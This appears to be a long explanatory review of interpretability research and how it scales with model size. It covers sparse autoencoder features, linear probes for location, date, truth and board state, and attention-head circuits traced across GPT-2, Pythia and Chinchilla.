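An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a number fᵢ for each feature in the dictionary, which is zero if the feature is inactive. The decoder multiplies each fᵢ by that feature's direction, dᵢ, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

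‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose the activations have only two entries, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for "San Francisco", (0, 1) for "bridge" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Golden Gate Bridge". With b = 0 and λ = 0.1, here are three ways to reconstruct x = (1.25, 1.6):

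| Active features | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco 1.25, bridge 1.6 | 0 | 2.85 | 0.285 |
| Golden Gate Bridge 2, San Francisco 0.05 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.205 |
| Golden Gate Bridge 2 | 0.0025 | 2.00 | 0.2025 |

The last has the lowest loss, although it is slightly inaccurate. This can be misleading, because the network might represent only the city and the bridge, and combine them when both apply. An SAE with a spare entry could still lower its loss by adding a direction for the combination, if it is common enough. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) suggests that large dictionaries may fill up with such combinations instead of finding new features.

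### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. Many features were active in one kind of text, such as DNA sequences or Arabic script. Others were active on one word in one kind of text. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing made the model more likely to predict "denominator" or "theorem" as the next word.

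These features were easier to understand than the model's neurons. Given a written description of a feature, a language model was right 74 percent of the time when judging whether the feature promoted a particular token. For neurons, it was right 58 percent of the time, and random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

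Some of the features were abstract in ways that researchers can test:

- **Across languages.** One feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. On the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, it had the highest average activation of any feature in each of the languages shown, including Chinese, Russian and Greek.
- **Across text and images.** The same feature was active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.
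- **Across instances and discussions.** Some features were active both on code with a security flaw and on general discussion of security flaws.

Another feature represents errors in code. It was active when Templeton and colleagues misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt" in all three programming languages they tried, but inactive on the same typo in an English sentence. It was also active on other mistakes, such as division by zero. Setting the feature to a high value on correct code made the model predict an error message, while setting it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model predict what the code would have printed without the bug.

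Templeton and colleagues expected richer features in Sonnet because it is much larger and more sophisticated than the one-layer model, but the two studies differ in much more than model size. The study of the one-layer model examined neurons, while the Sonnet study examined the residual stream and its largest dictionary had 256 times as many features. Templeton and colleagues also chose their most striking examples by hand, so these show that abstract features exist in Sonnet but not how common they are. The one-layer model reads only text, so it couldn't have features for images at any size.

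### Larger dictionaries split features

Base64 is a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for it using a sparse autoencoder with 512 features, three using one with 4,096, and many more using one with 16,384. They call this feature splitting. All three autoencoders were trained on the same model, so the additional base64 features came entirely from the increase in autoencoder size.

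The finer features can take more work to understand. Of the three base64 features, one was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings that activated it decoded to readable text.

In Sonnet, one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had features for some concepts that the smallest seemed to lack, including a group about earthquakes.

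Templeton and colleagues found a rough rule for when a concept gets its own feature. They searched for features representing individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appears in text. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that are ever active. By this rule, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion such features.

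About 65 percent of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features appears to include the inactive ones. If Sonnet has a billion concepts, the active features would cover about 1.2 percent of them. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

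Larger dictionaries tend to find rarer and more specific features, so a study that uses a larger dictionary for its larger model will tend to find such features there even if both models represent the same concepts. The number of features found is also a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary may summarize a longer list of true features. If so, researchers could start with a coarse description and add detail where they need it.

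### Explanation scores and random networks

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to describe by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that covering every layer of a model with 70 or 405 billion parameters could take hundreds of millions, or even billions, of feature descriptions.

The open-source research group EleutherAI developed two cheap ways to score descriptions of features. In detection, a language model uses the description to pick out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with some words marked and judges whether those are the words that activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

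Features from Llama-3 8B got worse scores than features from GPT-2, a much smaller model. EleutherAI suggested that the sparse autoencoders for Llama may have had fewer features relative to the model's width, or that the features may have needed more complex descriptions. Only the second explanation would mean that the larger model's features are harder to understand.

Even then, the difficulty might come from describing features by when they are active instead of by how they affect the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that, like the "John" neuron in Llama, is easiest to describe by what it promotes, in this case words about reputation. To predict when such a feature is active, an explainer has to approximate everything the model computes beforehand. That may get harder as models become more capable, while the feature's effect on the output could stay just as easy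 to describe.

Heap and colleagues compared trained and randomised Pythia models and found that fuzzing scores rose with model size in both. The gap between trained and random models was narrower at the largest sizes. Since the random models had learned nothing, higher scores in a larger model are not evidence that it has learned clearer concepts.

Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the model's residual stream has dimensions, so larger models had larger dictionaries. They suspected that this raised the scores, because features in a larger dictionary are more specific and it is easier to tell where they are active.

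Random networks can have describable features because the text itself has structure. A network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's representation with new random noise every time the word appeared, scores fell to near chance. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single tokens, but could make little sense of the rest.

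Unlike random networks, trained networks have features that become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. Spread is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a feature that is active on an arbitrary mixture of words also has a wide spread. In the noise experiment, the spread was consistently high even though there were no meaningful features to find.

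### Features shared between languages

Translation is a better test because a random network has no way to represent an English word and its Chinese equivalent alike. Features active on both must therefore reflect something the model has learned.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this idea to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. They took paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. The features came from a relative of the SAE that reconstructs what MLP layers compute. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. As a baseline, they calculated the same overlap for unrelated paragraphs.

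Most features in the first and last layers were specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared much more between languages. Features were shared more than twice as much in Haiku as in the smaller model. The difference was especially large between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. These pairs are better evidence of shared concepts than English and French, which have many names and word fragments in common that could produce some overlap on their own.

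This is the most direct evidence that features become more abstract as models grow, but it compares only two models, and Haiku may simply have been better at Chinese. Dictionary size could also affect the result. Suppose an English paragraph and its translation each activate 400 features, of which 200 are the same. The overlap is 200/600, or 0.33. If a larger dictionary splits 100 of the shared features into English and Chinese versions, the overlap falls to 100/700, or 0.14, although the model hasn't changed. A finer dictionary for Haiku would therefore tend to hide an increase in sharing, and a coarser one could make sharing appear to increase when it hasn't.

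Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that feature overlap also rises as text samples get longer, and worried that meaningless activations might be accumulating. To check, they compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. This suggests that overlap does reflect meaning, and that the model represents the topic more fully once it has read more.

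Other researchers have found the same division between layers in models not made by Anthropic. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined models whose training text was between 20 and 90 percent English. In every model, features in the middle layers were mostly multilingual, except those involving words such as articles and prepositions.

Arora and colleagues studied neurons rather than learned features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the model answered questions in several languages about the opposites of words. Hundreds of neurons, most common in the final layers, strongly encoded the language. Tens of neurons in the early and middle layers encoded the meaning of the word. Sharing between languages is therefore not an artefact of SAEs, but a study of one model cannot show whether this sharing increases with model size.

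A model that shares more features across languages could be easier to explain, since one description of the feature for "small" would cover several languages. But people may still be unable to name the shared concepts, and a larger model may have many more of them.

### Keeping the dictionary the same

Researchers can now compare models using dictionaries of the same size. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) released SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 features for the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, so that others could study feature splitting. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each model, it includes SAEs trained on the residual stream at the same four relative depths, with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features, and with the same targets for the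 average number of features active on a token (10, 50 or 150).

A researcher could repeat Anthropic's experiment by running the same translated paragraphs through all five models and measuring the overlap at the same depth, dictionary size and target. If the overlap rose with model size at every dictionary size, differences in dictionary size could not explain the rise. Repeating the measurement on randomised copies of each model would show how much of the overlap comes from names and numbers that the translations share.

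Even with a fixed dictionary, the comparison could be biased, because fifty active features might describe most of what a small model represents on a token but much less of what a large one does. The overlap would then cover only the large model's strongest and most common features, which may be the most likely to be shared. Repeating the test with 10 and 150 active features would help show whether this matters.

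McDougall and colleagues report interpretability scores only for the 1-billion-parameter model. Neither dictionary size nor the number of active features had much effect on those scores, although features that were active more often scored slightly lower. This is some evidence against Heap and colleagues' suspicion that larger dictionaries caused the rise in scores across the Pythia models, but the two groups used different kinds of SAE and different scoring tests. Outside researchers may have to make the comparison across Gemma sizes, because the Google DeepMind team has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, according to its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

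## Probing for truth, space, time and world state as models grow

An SAE produces a list of features that someone then has to describe. With a linear probe, the researcher chooses a property first and can look for it in every model, which makes models easier to compare. Probes usually recover familiar properties more accurately from larger models, but they don't show how much else there is to explain.

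### Reading a latitude from activations

To fit a probe for latitude, researchers run n city names through a model and record m activations for each. They arrange the activations in a table A with n rows and m columns, and the true latitudes in a column Y. They then choose the list of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise quirks of the cities used for fitting. A computer can find the solution in one step using the formula W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix.

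The researchers then test the probe on cities they left out. Suppose that there are only two activations per city, and the fitted probe is latitude = 20a₁ − 10a₂:

| Left-out city | a₁ | a₂ | Predicted latitude | Actual latitude | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 3.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Cairo | 2.0 | 0.6 | 34 | 30 | 16 |
| Quito | 0.9 | 1.0 | 8 | 0 | 64 |

The probe's squared errors add up to 180. Always guessing the average latitude, 30, would give a total of 1,800. The usual score, R², is 1 − 180/1,800, or 0.90. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For properties with categories, such as true and false, researchers usually report accuracy instead.

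A real model has thousands of activations per token, so a probe has thousands of weights and may learn to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. One check is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. Another is a control task, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. If the probe can learn those labels too, it can memorise, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence that the model represents the property.

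### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed for the locations of places and the dates of people, artworks and news events. Each of their six datasets had between about 20,000 and 40,000 names or headlines. They took the residual stream at the last token of each one. These are the R² scores on left-out examples in three Llama-2 models, 60 percent of the way through the layers:

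| Property | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

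Every Llama-2 score rises with model size. Scores also rose with size in Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but they were much lower. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected the gap was due to training data, since Llama-2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. More flexible probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones at any size.

A probe could score highly even if the model had only a separate feature for each country and no map. The probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and longitude, placing every city at the centre of its country, so the geography would come from the probe. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each city, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the city's true location than the city's own predicted position was.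 Random predictions would give 0.5.

For countries left out of the probes' training data, this error was 0.170 in the 7B model, 0.156 in the 13B model and 0.164 in the 70B model. All three are much better than chance, but worse than the error of about 0.07 for countries in that data. The probes tended to place a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models have a map in their own coordinates, and that the probes memorise how to convert it to latitude and longitude.

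A tenfold increase in size therefore made almost no difference to how well the world map extended to new countries, but the error in dating headlines from left-out years fell from 0.264 to 0.200.

A probe may also read information that the model never uses. Gurnee and Tegmark partly addressed this concern by finding single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. These neurons responded to location or date on their own, which suggests that the model uses such directions.

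### Othello and chess boards

Board games make good tests because the state of the board is known exactly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves without seeing a board. Non-linear probes could read the colour of the disc on each square from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly.

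Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got a very different result from the same model when they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white.

| Method | Best accuracy per square |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on a random network | 37.0% |
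| Always guessing the most common state | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The change of variable matters because a linear probe can add two variables but cannot multiply them. Let s be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when s × t = 1 and white when s × t = −1, and no weighted sum of s and t gets all four combinations right.

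A poor probe score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable, even if the model has a simple representation of a closely related one. If larger models represent the world using less familiar concepts, probes for familiar properties could perform worse on them even though the models represent their own concepts just as simply.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves. They added a probe direction to the activations to turn a "yours" disc into a "mine" disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. But late in the game, the model often identified the legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable, so it seems to have other ways of finding them too.

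Probes can read the Othello board from small models too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the mine-and-yours probe works even on a one-layer Othello model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, after training them on Othello.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, compared two chess models trained on the same 16 million human games. Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.1 percent accuracy in the 8-layer model (25 million parameters) and 99.6 percent in the 16-layer model (50 million parameters), or about 0.6 and 0.3 wrong squares per board, respectively. Probes on random networks of the same sizes scored about 75 percent, so much of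 the raw accuracy does not depend on training.

The board was most readable at layer 6 in the smaller model and layer 12 in the larger, which is three quarters of the way through each. At layer 6, the board was less readable in the larger model than in the smaller one, so comparing the models at the same layer number would have given the opposite result.

Karvonen also erased a piece from each model's internal board. This raised the share of moves that were legal on the altered board from about 41 percent to 90 percent in the smaller model and 92 percent in the larger.

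### True and false statements

Truth is harder to probe for because it often correlates with other properties. For example, true statements about cities tend to be more probable as text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate truth from probability by using simple statements on several topics and their negations. Llama-2-70B assigns the false statement "Paris is not in France" a higher probability than "Paris is not in" followed by any other country.

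The simplest of their probes uses the direction

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation on true statements and μ⁻ the average on false ones. They recorded most of these activations at the full stop, where the model seems to summarise the sentence.

The three Llama-2 models represented comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" differently. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe fitted to one kind would reverse the labels on the other. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along the same direction.

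Probes also carried over to new topics better in the two larger models. Probes fitted to the two kinds of number comparison judged translations of Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy in both models. But the simple probe did poorly in the 70B model when Marks and Tegmark fitted it to statements about cities and their negations.

They then tested whether the directions affect what the models say. They added θ to the activations on a false statement and measured the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. They divided this change by the normal gap between true and false statements. A result of 0 means that adding θ had no effect, while 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting θ from true statements gives the reverse test. All the statements were about Spanish words:

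| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons of both kinds | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction found from number comparisons had a much larger effect in the 70B model, which suggests that this model has a more general notion of truth. The direction found from likely text also had a considerable effect, even though probes fitted to such text did worse than chance on some of the other statements. So a direction may not represent truth even if it changes a model's answers.

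A toy model suggests why a direction for truth might form. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so the truth of one statement helps to predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones. A truth direction may therefore depend on how long a model has been trained as well as on its size.

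### Negation, counting and new tasks

Truth probes can fail even when the wording changes in simple ways. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of this kind almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, they classified nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

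Counting remained difficult in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On lists of five cities, a probe fitted to lists of two scored only 0.57, while one fitted to lists of five scored 0.82. So the model had some readable information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction considerably.

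*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) similarly found that truth probes generally failed on new tasks, and that the truth directions for different tasks were at right angles to each other. If so, a model may have many separate signals of correctness instead of one general signal, and researchers would have to find each one.

It is unclear how much larger models would help. Poulis and colleagues studied models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested negation in models of 7 to 70 billion, on the hypothesis that failures depend more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the paper found truth directions carried over well to simple logical changes, but less well to question-answering tasks. Its largest model was from a newer generation, Llama 3.1, than the smaller ones, which were from Llama 2, so its results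 don't isolate the effect of size.

Accuracy also rises with model size for other methods and properties. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) identified correct answers from neuron activations without fitting a probe. It was 70 percent accurate on Gemma-2-2B and 78 percent on Gemma-2-9B, though larger models also tend to have learned more of the answers. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) probed for six states, including whether a model treats a prompt as an evaluation. Average accuracy rose from 63 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 85 percent at 14 billion and almost 100 percent at 30 billion. But it was only 74 percent for a Llama-4 model, so size alone does not determine accuracy.

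### Accurate predictions from a patchy world model

A model can predict very well without having learned the rules that generate its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and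 velocities.

Vafa and colleagues tested Othello models by training them further on small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The models showed only a weak tendency to do this, and they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the results of Nanda and colleagues, because Othello-GPT can use its internal board to predict moves even if similar models don't rely on the board when they learn a new task.

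Vafa and colleagues also point out that an ordinary probe cannot show which description of the state a model uses when several are readable. In arithmetic, for example, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) could read the target quantity in 89 percent of 1,620 cases across three language models. But most pairs of quantities had more similar directions than chance would predict, partly because they depended on the same digits. If nearly everything is readable, a larger model's high probe scores are weak evidence of how it calculates.

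### Representations that sharpen with training or width

The matched Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes at a middle layer to recover a pairing from earlier in the text, with six possible answers. Over training, accuracy rose above chance (one in six) in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but never reliably in those with 160 and 410 million.

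In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) kept model size fixed and varied the number of training steps. The data came from a system that moves between three hidden states and produces a letter, A, B or C, at each step. To predict the next letter as well as possible, a model has to work out the probability of each state from the letters so far. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, and used linear probes to read these probabilities from their final layer.

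The probe error fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training reduced it by a similar factor. The models' predictions improved in a similar way, though this doesn't show that either improvement caused the other. In a single run ten times longer, the probe error rose again at around 50 million steps and then began to level off.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that probe scores can worsen because a finite transformer cannot compute the ideal probabilities exactly, so it settles on something close to them. Suppose the ideal value is 10, but the model's value is moving from 0 towards 11. The squared error falls from 100 to 0 as the value reaches 10, then rises to 1 as it settles at 11. A worsening probe score could therefore mean that the model is approaching a version of the concept slightly different from the researcher's.

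Width may matter too. Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) examined whether distances between activations reflect the directions that a model's final step uses to score possible next tokens. In Pythia models with a residual stream of up to 1,024 numbers, the late layers gradually lost this property during training, even as predictions improved, while models with at least 2,048 numbers kept it. The dividing line falls between the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same place as in the study of pairings. The smaller models still contained the information, but a few dominant directions obscured it, and removing those directions restored the property.

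Xu rewrote the paper in November 2026 as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and its main text no longer makes this claim about scale. The new version shows that distance can be a poor guide to how much a change affects the model's prediction. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may give "cup" and "glass" almost equal probability, so a tiny change in their relative scores can switch which one ranks higher.

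In all ten models Xu tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, such differences lay largely in the directions that the final step amplifies least. Changes along these directions moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. Xu measured this only at the end of the network. If it also holds in earlier layers, comparisons of model sizes based on distances between activations, including Xu's original one, could miss differences that affect the model's predictions.

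## Whether circuits found in small models hold in large ones

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not how the network uses it. To find that out, researchers look for circuits. Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, and researchers have mostly done it in small models. If large models use the same circuits, much of that work carries over, and understanding a large model takes less effort than its size suggests. For simple tasks, large models often seem to use the same methods as small ones, but with more and different parts.

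### Swapping activations between prompts

Many of the circuits researchers have found in language models consist mainly of attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to every token so far and copies information mainly from those with the largest weights.

To find the heads that matter for a task, researchers use activation patching:

1. They run the model on a prompt that it should complete with "Mary": "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".
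2. They run it on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as one that ends "Mary gave a drink to", and save the activations.
3. They run the first prompt again with one head's activation replaced by the saved one, and measure how much the answer changes.

The usual measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the difference is d, "Mary" is e^d times as likely as "John". Suppose d is 3.5 on the first prompt, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as likely, and −3.5 on the second. If swapping in one head's activation from the second prompt lowers d to 1.4, that head alone has moved d 30 percent of the way to −3.5.

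Patching finds only the parts that behave differently on the two prompts. A head that detects that a name should come next would behave the same way on both, so swapping its activation would change nothing.

Researchers then test a candidate circuit as Gao and colleagues did, by fixing everything outside it at average activations and checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

### How GPT-2 small chooses "Mary"

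Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a form of patching to explain how GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, completes the sentence about John and Mary. They started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that directly affected the ones they had already found. The resulting circuit has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared.
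2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", look at the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With every other head fixed at its average, it kept 87 percent of the model's score difference between the two names. Because the circuit uses repetition to rule out a name, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause mistakes. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model score "John" above "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

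But the circuit is incomplete. When the researchers switched off all three name-mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. In the worst case, the gap between them was 87 percent of the original score difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The explanation also omits the MLP layers, although the model fails without them.

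Researchers still use this small model and task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, compares the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right with those it gets wrong. In an early, brief look at GPT-2 medium, about three times the size, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output. But some of those heads didn't attend to either name, which suggested that the larger model was doing something more complicated.

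### The same tasks in larger Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits more systematically in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Besides the task with two names, they tested whether the models could choose "he" or "she" to match a name, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

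The algorithm for choosing "Mary" mostly carried over. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In each model from 160 million parameters up, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the expected heads, compared with all the heads that could have affected that step. The scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the answer. At a score of 50 percent, other heads could account for the other half of the effect.

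The kinds of heads were mostly the same too, with some exceptions. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads had opposite effects in GPT-2 and Pythia. These heads lower the probability of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they made the right answer less likely, but in Pythia they helped by making the wrong answer, "John", less likely.

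The exact heads differed between models and even changed during the training of a single model. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and performance stayed steady. A map of individual heads can therefore become outdated while the algorithm it describes remains correct.

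Circuits also tended to have more parts in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. These figures come from at most six model sizes, so the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance. Larger models also have more heads, with 1,024 in the 2.8-billion-parameter model compared with 48 in the smallest. So the number of parts in a circuit can rise while their share of the model falls, as with the neurons needed per token.

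### Induction heads

The best example of a mechanism that appears at every size is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a previous-token head first records in the residual stream at "Sally" that the word before it was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head uses that record to attend to "Sally" and copies it to the output. The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, so the mechanism needs at least two layers, and researchers first described it in a two-layer model.

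In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, almost regardless of size. Tigges and colleagues note that earlier work found the same in other models, after 2 to 5 billion tokens. Name-mover heads also appeared at similar times across sizes, after 2 to 8 billion tokens. This suggests that the training text largely determines when these mechanisms form.

Even so, a researcher who assumes that a familiar kind of head plays its usual role in a new circuit can misunderstand the circuit. In the GPT-2 small circuit that predicts "Mary", the induction heads mark where "John" first appeared, instead of copying the next word to the output as they usually do.

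### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

The Pythia study used tasks that nearly all the models could do, and most of the models ended up about equally good at them. It therefore couldn't test abilities that only large models have. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, chose such an ability in Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, where guessing scores 25 percent:

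| Model size | Accuracy when choosing a letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to their multiple-choice letters. It also failed a simpler test that required no factual knowledge, so it had no working circuit to study. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is hard to learn.

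The methods themselves worked well at this size. Chinchilla has 5,200 components at the last token, counting each attention head and each MLP layer as one, and 45 of them accounted for 80 percent of the direct effect in favor of the correct letter. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from another question, the model usually gave that question's correct letter.

They could also sort the heads into types. "Content gatherer" heads bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output.

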